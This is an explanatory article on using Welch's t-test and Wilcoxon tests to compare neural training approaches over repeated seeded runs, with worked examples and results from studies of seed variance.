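# Welch's t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two neural learning approaches over repeated training runs

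## Why one training run per approach cannot settle a comparison

Random numbers set a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and often decide which units a training step leaves out. Running the same code on the same data with different random numbers therefore produces a network with a different test score. To find out whether a new training approach beats an old one, a researcher needs to run each several times and then test whether the gap between the two sets of scores is larger than chance alone would produce. Two common significance tests for this are Welch's t-test, which compares the average scores of the two sets, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores.

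Researchers commonly train each approach only once, compare the two test scores, and apply a significance test to the test examples. Explaining what is wrong with this requires a few terms.

### Approaches, models and p-values

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguished learning approaches from models, which researchers often confuse. A *learning approach* is the whole training procedure, including the network architecture, optimiser, loss function and data handling. A *model* is one particular set of trained weights. For a program that marks the names of people and places in news text, "a two-layer recurrent network, trained in batches of 32 sentences" describes part of an approach, while the file of weights saved after one training run is a model.

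A *run* is one complete training of an approach, and it yields one model and one score. The *seed* is the number that fixes the sequence of random choices in a run. The *score distribution* is the distribution of test scores that the approach would give over all possible seeds. Reimers and Gurevych retrained a published name tagger with different seeds and obtained F1 scores from 89.88% to 91.00%. (F1 combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model finds.) A single reported score is one draw from such a distribution, and the wider the distribution, the further the draw can land from the average. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports that the spread can rise again at some training-set sizes, so adding training data can make a single-run score less reliable.

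The remaining terms belong to significance testing in general. The *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test assumes true until the data count against it, for example "the two approaches have the same mean score". The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose two approaches differ by half a point on average and the p-value is 0.03. If the approaches really had the same mean, a gap of half a point or more would turn up in about 3 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. (This is different from a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading.)

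Researchers choose a p-value threshold in advance, called the *nominal level* and usually set at 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The *false-positive rate*, or type I error rate, is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. If a test rejects in 50 of 1,000 comparisons between equally good approaches, its false-positive rate is 5%. A test is *calibrated* if this rate equals its nominal level, conservative if the rate is lower (such as 2% at a nominal level of 5%), and inflated if it is higher (such as 20%). The most direct way to measure the rate is a *self-comparison*, which involves running one approach many times with different seeds, splitting the runs into two groups, and counting how often the test finds a difference between the groups.

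### What a test over test items can establish

The significance tests that usually accompany a single-run comparison work on the test examples. The most popular is the bootstrap, and the blog post *Statistical significance testing* describes the version common in machine translation. Each system translates a test set once, say 300 sentences. The researcher then draws 300 sentences from that set at random with replacement, so some sentences repeat and others drop out, and scores both systems on the new set. After 1,000 such draws, the share in which one system wins indicates how much its lead depends on the particular sentences in the test set. The approximate randomisation test has a similar purpose. It repeatedly shuffles the data by deciding at random, for each example, whether to swap the two systems' outputs, and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one.

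Both procedures hold the two trained models fixed. Their null hypothesis is that these two models would perform equally well on the whole population of texts from which the test items come. Rejecting it supports a claim about those two models, but gives little evidence about whether a new run of each approach would produce the same ranking, because the calculation does not vary the seed. The blog reports a paired bootstrap test on two translation models that differed only in their seed, and one came out superior at p = 0.03. A single pair cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that changing the seed alone can produce a significant difference.

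Comparing single trained models is appropriate when, for example, a company has to choose between two finished networks. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that when a leaderboard aims to rank the best model anyone has found for each architecture, a bootstrap over the test set is suitable and extra seeds only add weaker models to the comparison. But one better model is not enough to show that the approach behind it is better. Reimers and Gurevych cite two examples of this mistake, both based on one model per entrant. The organisers of a shared task, a public competition on a common dataset, called the winning model the best overall system, and a well-known vision paper called the winner of an image-recognition contest that year's best approach.

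### One tagger against itself

To measure how often the inference fails, Reimers and Gurevych compared an approach with itself. They used a BiLSTM-CRF tagger, a recurrent network that processes each sentence in both directions and then chooses the labels of all words jointly. For each of seven standard tagging tasks in English and German, they trained 100,000 models that differed only in the seed. They randomly assigned half to "approach A" and half to "approach Ã", then compared models from the two halves with a bootstrap of 10,000 samples at a nominal level of 0.05. Since A and Ã are the same approach, a sound method for comparing approaches should find a difference in about 5% of cases.

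They tried two ways of picking the models to compare. In the first, they took a single run of each approach. In the second, they trained 50 models per approach and took the one with the highest score on the development set (labelled data set aside for tuning), much as entrants in shared tasks do.

| Task | Single runs: "significant" | Best of 50 runs: "significant" | F1 gap typical of p just under 0.05 | F1 gap that 5% of single-run pairs exceed |
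|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, entities | 28.96% | 24.86% | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| ACE 2005, events | 34.48% | 29.08% | 1.97 | 4.32 |
| CoNLL 2000, phrase chunks | 18.36% | 15.84% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 31.02% | 21.72% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| CoNLL 2003, German names | 33.20% | 25.68% | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| GermEval 2014, German names | 26.80% | 16.72% | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| TempEval 3, events | 10.72% | 9.38% | 1.19 | 1.48 |

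Single runs of the same approach differed "significantly" in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases, two to seven times the nominal level. As the last two columns show, changing only the seed can shift the score by more than the gap needed for significance. On the ACE event task, the bootstrap reported significance for a lead of about two points, but one in twenty pairs of runs that differed only in their seed were more than 4.3 points apart. The largest gap between two runs was 9.04 points.

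The bootstrap worked as designed. Many of those pairs probably did contain one better model and one worse model, and the test detected the difference. The error is to conclude from this that the approaches differ. Readers of such papers tend to treat the procedure as a test of whether the two approaches are equally good, and for that purpose its false positive rate is far too high.

### Why picking the best run does not help

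Choosing the best of 50 runs lowered the false-alarm rates only to between 9.4% and 29.1%. Many practitioners would have expected a larger drop, because the development set exposes runs that get stuck in a poor solution, which ought to leave each approach at its best. Choosing from more runs would not have solved the problem. On the English name task, the false-alarm rate fell as the number of candidate runs grew, levelled off at around 40 to 50, and was still 21.06% with 100.

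The explanation of Reimers and Gurevych starts from the fact that a development score is itself a noisy measurement. Write a model's score on a finite dataset as its true performance on the whole population plus an error that comes from the particular items in that dataset. Now take two models from one approach:

- Model 1 has a true performance of 80%. The development items happen to be unkind to it (−2) and the test items kind (+1), so it scores 78% in development and 81% on the test.
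- Model 2 has a true performance of 76%. Its errors go the other way (+2 and −1), so it also scores 78% in development, and 75% on the test.

The development set gives no reason to prefer either. If the rival approach submits a model with a test score of 79%, the outcome depends on which of the two the researcher happened to pick: model 1 wins by two points, model 2 loses by four. In general, for two models with equal development scores,

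$$\text{test}_1 - \text{test}_2 = (e^{\text{dev}}_2 - e^{\text{dev}}_1) + (e^{\text{test}}_1 - e^{\text{test}}_2),$$

where each *e* is the error from a finite dataset. In the example this gives 4 + 2 = 6 points. The errors of the development set pass straight into the test comparison, and a bootstrap over the test items takes no account of them.

The size of the effect depends on how well development scores predict test scores, and in these experiments they predicted them poorly. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.02 on TempEval to 0.42 on the German CoNLL data. From a regression of test score on development score, Reimers and Gurevych estimated that two ACE event models with identical development scores could differ by up to 3.68 points on the test set (a 95% range). For phrase chunking, the figure was 0.25. They recommend a development set about as large as the test set,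 although researchers often keep it small to save data for training. Their main recommendation is to compare sets of runs instead of single models. With 25 runs per side, the false alarm rate on the same taggers fell to about 5%.

In image classification, training runs that score well on one set of test images can have almost no advantage on another. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. After full-length training, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half. The best run on the first half scored below average on the second.

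Jordan's result also limits how far the findings on taggers generalize. Scores on the full test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, but Jordan estimates that the models' true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points. Nearly all the visible spread came from the finite test set, so any two runs were about equally good and a test over items should raise few false alarms. The problem is severe when seeds produce models of truly different quality, and a researcher with one run per approach cannot tell whether they do. Jordan found such differences in two settings. The first was unstable training. When he adapted the larger version of the language model BERT to a paraphrase task, true accuracy varied by about 2.08 points between runs, against 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was test data of a different kind from the training data, such as sketches for a network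 trained on photographs.

### Two sources of variation

A test score varies with both the seed and the choice of test items, and an error bar that covers only one of these may be far too short. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, measured both kinds of variation on the same tasks. For a BERT classifier of sentiment in financial news, a bootstrap over test items gave an F1 of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Over 100 seeds, the mean was 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.111. The 0.96 was thus 0.13 above the mean over seeds, a far larger gap than its item-based error bar would suggest. Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model individually, and careful tuning might well shrink the spread across seeds. Still, they found published claims of superiority that rested on gaps of 0.008 to 0.017, with no mention of variation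 across seeds.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, considered both sources of variation together. They trained BERT from scratch 25 times and released the models so that others could test claims about the training procedure as well as about a single trained model. In one case study, they compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The first continued training existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and the second trained new models on such text from the start. Each approach had 25 models, and the test covered 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The same data can therefore provide strong or weak evidence, depending on which sources of variation the analyst includes.

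Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, put the two sources into a formula. Let σ² be the variance of true performance between seeds, and *v* the variance that comes from a finite sample of test items. If every run has its own test sample, the score of a single run has variance σ² + *v*, and the difference between the averages of two approaches with *n* runs each has variance

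$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + v_A}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + v_B}{n}.$$

A larger test set shrinks only *v*. The seed part goes down only with more runs.

Knopov and Shvai then simulated an analyst who ignores variation between seeds. Two equally good approaches shared one test set of 4,000 items, and the analyst computed a 95% confidence interval for their difference by resampling only the items. Such an interval should contain the true difference, here zero, in 95% of repetitions. At the largest seed variation they tried, it did so in only about 53%, so an analyst using it as a significance test would find a difference between equal approaches nearly half the time. Coverage stayed near 53% from two runs per approach up to twelve. More runs brought the averages closer to the truth, but they also narrowed the interval, because its width never reflected seed variation. When Knopov and Shvai resampled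 runs as well as items, coverage under the same conditions was 83.5% with two runs per approach and 94 to 95% with five to eight. They note that the item-only interval is valid for comparing two fixed models.

### The problem in 2026

Researchers still rely heavily on small differences between single runs. One example is research on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break down a language model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. New variants are compared on a benchmark suite called SAEBench, often with small margins between them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) took one finished autoencoder and ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds. From the standard deviation *s* of the five scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that is credible at the 5% level, about 3.93 *s*.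 For sae-probes, the most reliable benchmark, this threshold is 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 is too small to be credible. For one setting of a benchmark called spurious correlation removal, the threshold is about 0.09, and the mean score is only 0.35.

These thresholds are, if anything, too lenient for single-run comparisons, because Chanin obtained them without retraining anything. They capture a third source of variation, the randomness of the evaluation procedure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two architectures in a grid-world game, separates the three sources: the training seed, the map on which the agent plays, and the noise that remains when the same weights play the same map again. Chanin did train new models in a separate experiment, using four variants of one autoencoder design and three training seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 benchmark scores showed a reliable difference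 between the variants. On nine scores, a different variant came first with each seed, though he points out that chance alone could account for that many.

Scores also vary between runs in language-model fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with new seeds while holding the data, settings and benchmark constant. The variation from training was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. Until then, the researchers had compared recipes as if rerunning one would give the same score.

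### What a shared test set does to the claim

Repeated runs deal with the seed. They leave the test items where they were, because in practice nearly everyone scores all runs of both approaches on one benchmark. Knopov and Shvai work out what the comparison then means. Given a test set *T*, the runs of each approach are independent repetitions of one experiment, "train, then score on *T*", and the usual tests on the run scores apply without change. What they estimate is the difference between the approaches on *T*:

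$$\Delta(T) = \Delta + d_A(T) - d_B(T).$$

Here Δ is the difference over the whole population, and each *d* is how much this test set happens to favour or penalise one of the approaches. The effects cancel if the test set is equally hard for both. A test set that suits approach A shifts the result, and more runs do not reduce that shift. The shift also does not affect the spread between runs, so it cannot be detected there.

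If the items are a random sample from some population, resampling them can estimate part of this uncertainty by showing how much the result could change with another sample. Allowing the occupations to vary too raised the p-value of Sellam and colleagues from 0.005 to 0.132. The smaller value is right for a claim about those 60 occupations, but a claim about occupations of that kind needs the larger one. Resampling cannot show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark, which requires results on several benchmarks.

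The training data raise the same issue. Reimers and Gurevych define a superior approach as one that does better over fresh training, development and test sets, but they concede that hardly anyone can collect those. Which approach does better may depend on the dataset and on the size of the training set. Settings such as the learning rate matter as well, and *We need to talk about random seeds* objects that varying the seed alone covers only a small and biased slice of the models an architecture can produce. Knopov and Shvai nonetheless think that researchers usually mean to ask about the difference on the given benchmark. A low p-value from repeated runs is evidence of that difference for one test set, one body of training data and one choice of settings.

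## How Welch's t-test works on two sets of runs

Welch's t-test uses scores from several runs of each approach to test the null hypothesis that the two score distributions have the same mean. It divides the gap between the two average scores by an estimate of how much that gap would vary if the researcher repeated all the runs with new seeds. A gap several times larger than this estimate is evidence against the null hypothesis. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's test allows one approach's scores to vary more between runs than the other's.

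Take an invented example. A researcher trains approaches A and B six times each, with twelve different seeds, and measures the accuracy of all twelve models on one test set, in percent:

- A: 91.23, 90.84, 91.02, 91.51, 90.93, 91.34
- B: 90.71, 90.91, 90.42, 91.05, 90.53, 90.62

### From scores to a t statistic

A averages 91.145 and B 90.707, so A leads by 0.438 points. To judge that lead, the researcher needs to know how much scores vary between runs. The sample variance measures this through the squared distances of the scores from their average:

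$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The divisor is *n* − 1 because scores lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by *n* would make the estimate too small on average. The square root of this estimate, *s*, is the sample standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run's score is from the average.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91.145 | 90.707 |
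| Sum of squared distances from the mean | 0.3334 | 0.2801 |
| Sample variance *s*² (sum divided by 5) | 0.0667 | 0.0560 |
| Standard deviation *s* | 0.258 | 0.237 |
| Variance of the mean, *s*²/6 | 0.0111 | 0.0093 |

An average of six runs varies less than a single run, and its variance is one sixth as large (last row). Since the runs of A and B are independent, the variances of the two averages add up to the variance of the gap. The square root of that sum is the standard error of the gap:

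$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}} = \sqrt{0.0111+0.0093} = 0.143$$

The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B}{SE} = \frac{0.438}{0.143} = 3.07$$

### Degrees of freedom and the p-value

If the researcher knew the true variances and the scores were normal, t would follow the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. A value of at least 3.07 in either direction would then have a probability of about 0.002. But the standard error is estimated from only twelve scores. When those scores happen to lie close together, the standard error is too small and t is too large, so large values are more common than under the normal distribution.

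William Gosset, writing as "Student", dealt with this problem for the mean of a single sample in 1908. The resulting t-distribution looks like the normal distribution but has heavier tails. How heavy they are depends on the *degrees of freedom*, ν, which express how much information the variance estimate contains. A variance estimated from *n* runs has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and the t-distribution approaches the normal as ν increases.

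Welch's standard error combines two variance estimates, which may differ in size and reliability. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives the combination a single number of degrees of freedom:

$$\nu = \frac{\left(\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}\right)^2}{\frac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\frac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

The formula comes from matching variances. If scores are normal with true variance σ², the estimate *s*²/*n* varies from experiment to experiment with variance 2(σ²/*n*)²/(*n* − 1). A single variance estimate with mean *m* and ν degrees of freedom would have variance 2*m*²/ν. We set this equal to the sum of the variances of the estimates for A and B, solve for ν, and replace the unknown true variances with the sample variances.

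In the example, the numerator is 0.000418 and the denominator 0.0000421, so ν is about 9.9. ν is never below the smaller of *n*<sub>A</sub> − 1 and *n*<sub>B</sub> − 1 (here 5) or above *n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub> − 2 (here 10). With equal numbers of runs, ν equals the upper limit when the sample variances are equal, and falls towards the lower limit as one approach accounts for more of the total variance.

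The two-sided p-value is the area under the t-distribution above 3.07 and below −3.07, which is about 0.012 with 9.9 degrees of freedom. A one-sided test, which tests only whether A outperforms B, would halve the p-value to 0.006, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores.

Real training runs can be much noisier. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm on a simulated running task, with five runs each. The average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, a lead of 39%, but the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. These figures give a standard error of 745, a t of 1.85, 7.4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.1.

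### The confidence interval

The same quantities give a 95% confidence interval for the true difference between the means:

$$(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) \pm t_{0.975,\,\nu}\cdot SE = 0.438 \pm 2.23 \times 0.143$$

The multiplier 2.23 is the critical value, which t must exceed in either direction for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The interval runs from 0.12 to 0.76 points. It excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so it leads to the same decision as the test, but it also shows how large the advantage might be. If A costs more to train and is worth adopting only for a gain of at least 0.3 points, these twelve runs are not enough to decide whether to adopt it, despite the p-value of 0.012.

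### The Behrens–Fisher problem

Comparing the means of two normal populations is harder when their variances may differ. In *Practical recipes to solve the Behrens-Fisher problem*, Thomasse defines the problem as this comparison when both variances and their ratio are unknown. It is named after Walter-Ulrich Behrens and Ronald Fisher, who worked on it in 1929 and 1935.

If both approaches have the same standard deviation σ, the problem has an exact solution. Under the null hypothesis, the gap between the averages and its estimated standard error are both proportional to σ. Dividing the gap by the standard error therefore cancels σ, and the result, t, follows a t-distribution. If the standard deviations differ, their ratio σ<sub>A</sub>/σ<sub>B</sub> does not cancel. The distribution of t then depends on this unknown ratio, and so does the false-positive rate at any fixed critical value.

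Welch (1938), in *The significance of the difference between two means*, found that the ordinary t-test can mislead when variances are unequal, and that a test with a separate variance estimate for each group is less prone to bias. He also found that a third test, based on Fisher's theory of inference, did not appear valid. Welch (1947), in *The Generalization of Students Problem When Several Different Population Variances Are Involved*, considered estimates whose error combines any number of unknown variances. He gave the form of an exact solution and developed it as a series, which converges quickly for large samples.

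Statistical software usually uses the simpler degrees-of-freedom formula, which involves two approximations. It treats the sum of two variance estimates as a single estimate with the same mean and variance, and it calculates ν from uncertain sample variances. Knopov and Shvai note that the Behrens–Fisher problem has no exact solution of the standard t form. According to Sawilowsky, statisticians have known the exact distribution of Welch's statistic for normal data since 1961. The test remains approximate because that distribution depends on the variance ratio, which is unknown.

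An exact test is possible at a price. A researcher could pair each run of A with a random run of B and apply a one-sample t-test to the six differences. This leaves only 5 degrees of freedom instead of 9.9, and the result depends on the pairing. (Pairing runs that share a seed is a different matter, which a later section takes up.)

### How Student's test differs

Student's two-sample test assumes equal variances and therefore pools the scores of both approaches into one estimate:

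$$s_p^2 = \frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{s_p^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

Student's test always has *n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub> − 2 degrees of freedom. In the example, the pooled variance is 0.0613 and the standard error is 0.143, the same as in Welch's test. With equal numbers of runs, the two standard errors are algebraically identical, so t is the same and only the degrees of freedom differ. Student's test uses 10 instead of 9.9, and its p-value also rounds to 0.012.

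The choice matters much more when the numbers of runs differ, as when a researcher reuses twenty old runs of a baseline but can run a compute-heavy new approach only five times. *The unequal variance t-test is an underused alternative to Student's t-test* (Ruxton, 2006) reproduces simulations by Coombs, Algina and Oltman that drew all scores from normal distributions with equal means and measured false-positive rates at a nominal level of 5%.

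| Sample sizes | Standard deviations | Student | Welch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 11 | 1 and 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 and 11 | 4 and 1 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 11 and 21 | 1 and 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 and 21 | 4 and 1 | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 and 21 | 1 and 4 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 25 and 25 | 1 and 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 25 and 25 | 4 and 1 | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The rates of 15.5% and 1.2% arise because pooling gives more weight to the larger sample. When the 11 scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the 21 scores a standard deviation of 1, the true standard error of the gap is 1.23, but the pooled variance gives a standard error of only 0.91 on average. Student's test then rejects too often when the gap is due to chance. If the larger sample is the noisier one, the true standard error is 0.92 and the pooled figure is 1.23, so the test rarely rejects and would also miss many real differences.

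### Which test should be the default

Ruxton recommends Welch's test unless there is a strong reason, independent of the data, to expect equal variances. Researchers comparing learning approaches seldom have such a reason, since changing the optimiser or architecture can affect the stability of training as well as the average score. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), two well-known algorithms trained 192 times each on one task had standard deviations that differed by 15%. A difference of that size makes Student's test only slightly less reliable, but a researcher with five runs cannot distinguish it from a much larger one.

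Ruxton advises against first testing whether the variances differ and then choosing between Student's and Welch's tests, because this two-step procedure controls the false-positive rate less well than using Welch's test every time. He also says that when software prints both results, researchers should look only at the test they chose beforehand. Twelve years later, Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2018), in *Striving for Simple but Effective Advice for Comparing the Central Tendency*, still recommended Welch's test, under the name of Satterthwaite, as the simple choice.

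R runs Welch's test by default and switches to Student's test if the user sets `var.equal = TRUE`. In Python, SciPy's `ttest_ind` runs Student's test unless the user sets `equal_var=False`, so a paper that reports "a t-test" computed in Python may well have used Student's test.

Welch's test loses some power when the variances really are equal. Höfler (2026), in *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup*, points out that Student's test is then the most powerful test for a difference in means, but adds that its conditions seldom hold in practice. The loss is small for samples of moderate size, and Ruxton describes the power of the two tests as similar. It is much larger with only two or three runs. Knopov and Shvai measured it for equivalence tests, which try to show that two approaches differ by less than a set margin and can use either standard error. With normal scores and equal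 variances, Welch's version lost up to 21 percentage points of power at two runs per approach and 9 points at three. In the settings where the tests had useful power, the loss was at most 2.7 points at five runs and 0.7 at eight. The figures may differ for ordinary difference tests, but the cause is the same. With very few runs, the two sample variances often differ widely by chance, which lowers the degrees of freedom even though the true variances are equal.

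Some statisticians reject Welch's test as a default. The 2025 data release *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* describes simulations confirming that the test is accurate for normal scores with unequal variances and sample sizes, but its false-positive rate was too high for skewed scores with unequal sample sizes. Curtis, in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, warned R users of the same kind of failure and suggested they consider switching back to Student's test. The data release also objects that two groups with different variances are unlikely to have exactly equal means, so protecting against that case is of little use. This objection is less convincing for training runs, because a change meant to stabilise training may narrow the spread of scores but barely change the average.

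The objection about skewed scores is a good reason to train both approaches the same number of times, which removes most of the difference between Student's test and Welch's test. When the numbers of runs differ, Student's test has large, well-documented errors under unequal variances, so Welch's test is safer for scores that are not strongly skewed.

### What the test assumes

Welch's test requires the runs to be independent, both within each approach and between the two. Knowing one run's score must not help predict how far another run's score will be from its approach's mean. Runs that start from the same checkpoint can violate this, but scoring all runs on the same test set does not, as long as the claim is about that test set. The scores must also be a fair sample of what the approach produces. If the researcher reports only the best six of ten runs, the standard error formula no longer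 applies.

The test also requires that, under the null hypothesis, the difference between the averages divided by its *estimated* standard error approximately follows a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. This holds for normal scores, apart from the small error in Welch's approximation. Normal scores are not strictly necessary, because with many runs the averages are nearly normal even when single scores are not, and the estimated standard error is close to the true one. A later section examines how far real scores depart from normality and how much it matters.

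### Two or three runs per approach

With very few runs, the sample standard deviation is an unreliable estimate of the true one. For normally distributed scores, the table shows the range that contains the ratio of the two in 95% of samples. The last column gives the two-sided critical value at the 5% level when both approaches have *n* runs. This value can vary for a given *n* because the degrees of freedom depend on the data.

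| Runs per approach | Sample SD divided by true SD (95% of samples) | Degrees of freedom | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 to 2.24 | 1 to 2 | 12.71 to 4.30 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.92 | 2 to 4 | 4.30 to 2.78 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 1.60 | 5 to 10 | 2.57 to 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 9 to 18 | 2.26 to 2.10 |

If the researcher in the example had stopped after the first three runs of each approach, A would still lead by 0.35 points, but t would be 1.93 on 3.8 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.13 and a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.86. After two runs each, the sample variances would have been 0.076 and 0.020, giving 1.5 degrees of freedom and a critical value of about 6, compared with 4.30 for Student's t-test.

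Independence matters at any number of runs, but the normality assumption matters most at two or three. Two runs of an approach sometimes get nearly the same score by luck, which makes the standard error very small and t very large. The large critical value compensates for this, but it is calculated from how often such near-coincidences happen when scores are normal. If they happen more often, for example because most runs cluster tightly and a few fail badly, the critical value may be too small. With more runs, the averages and variance estimates become less sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Three runs are too few to reduce that sensitivity much, and too few to show what the shape is.

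Researchers use the test with as few as three runs per approach because training large models is expensive. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a new language-model design and three alternatives with three seeds each, then applied one-sided Welch tests to the prediction error on held-out text. The new design had lower error than two of the alternatives (t = 6.78, p = 0.0017 and t = 7.88, p = 0.0022). The larger t has the larger p-value because the spreads were more unequal in that comparison, which left about 3.0 degrees of freedom instead of 3.6. Both p-values are well below 0.05, but their exact values depend on the far tails of the t-distribution and are only as reliable as the assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

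## How the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works, and how it differs from the rank-sum test

With few runs per approach, the p-value of Welch's test depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Rank tests don't need this assumption. They replace the measurements with ranks and calculate the p-value as the fraction of equally likely arrangements that are at least as extreme as the observed one. Frank Wilcoxon proposed two such tests in a 1945 paper, the signed-rank test for paired scores and the rank-sum test for two independent samples. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney developed the rank-sum test further in 1947, so many papers call it the Mann-Whitney test.

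The two tests are easy to confuse because their names are similar and some software runs both with the same function. According to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the manual page for `wilcox.test`, that function performs the rank-sum test unless the user sets `paired = TRUE`, in which case it performs the signed-rank test. In Python, SciPy has a separate function for each, and the one named `wilcoxon` performs the signed-rank test. In a paper, the term "Wilcoxon test" alone could therefore refer to either.

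### The signed-rank test

The signed-rank test needs pairs. Suppose the researcher with six runs each of A and B pairs them in the order in which they stand in the results file. The test takes the difference within each pair and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs:

| Pair | A | B | Difference | Rank of absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.23 | 90.71 | +0.52 | 4 |
| 2 | 90.84 | 90.91 | −0.07 | 1 |
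| 3 | 91.02 | 90.42 | +0.60 | 5 |
| 4 | 91.51 | 91.05 | +0.46 | 3 |
| 5 | 90.93 | 90.53 | +0.40 | 2 |
| 6 | 91.34 | 90.62 | +0.72 | 6 |

The test then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The positive ranks sum to 20, and the only negative difference has rank 1. The two sums must total 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21, so either one determines the other.

Under the null hypothesis, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, so a difference of any given size, such as 0.72, is as likely to favour B as A. The six signs then behave like six tosses of a fair coin, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The negative ranks add up to 1 or less in two of these patterns, one with no negative differences and one in which only the smallest difference is negative. Two mirror-image patterns favour B just as strongly. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4/64 = 0.0625,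 slightly too large to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

Going through every pattern by hand is feasible for six pairs but not for 25, which have more than 33 million. A recursion makes the count quick. Let *c<sub>n</sub>*(*w*) be the number of sign patterns of *n* differences in which the negative ranks add up to *w*. The largest difference, with rank *n*, is either positive or negative, so

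$$c_n(w) = c_{n-1}(w) + c_{n-1}(w-n).$$

The test uses the sizes of the differences only to rank them. If the sixth difference were 7.2 instead of 0.72, the p-value would stay the same, but the t statistic would change considerably. The simpler sign test ignores size and counts only how many differences are positive. With five positive differences out of six, its p-value is 14/64 = 0.22. The signed-rank test gives a much lower p-value because B's one win was also the narrowest of the six results.

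### The rank-sum test

The rank-sum test does not use pairs. It puts all twelve scores in one list and ranks them from lowest to highest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.42 | 90.53 | 90.62 | 90.71 | 90.84 | 90.91 | 90.93 | 91.02 | 91.05 | 91.23 | 91.34 | 91.51 |
| Approach | B | B | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | A |

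A's ranks add up to 53 and B's to 25. Software usually reports the statistic *U*, which subtracts the smallest sum that six ranks could have:

$$U_A = R_A - \frac{n_A(n_A+1)}{2} = 53 - 21 = 32.$$

More directly, *U*<sub>B</sub> is the number of pairs, one run from each approach, in which B has the higher score. Six runs of A and six of B form 36 pairs. A has the higher score in 32 of them and B in the other 4, so *U*<sub>B</sub> = 4.

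If both approaches have the same score distribution, A is equally likely to hold any six of the twelve ranks, and there are 924 ways to choose them. B wins 4 or fewer of the 36 pairwise comparisons in 12 of these splits, and A does in another 12, so the p-value is 24/924, or about 0.026. Welch's test gave 0.012 for the same scores.

The rank-sum test depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves its p-value unchanged. Replacing accuracy with its logarithm, for example, gives the same result. The signed-rank test's p-value can change because the test ranks the sizes of the paired differences, and such a transformation can change which differences are larger.

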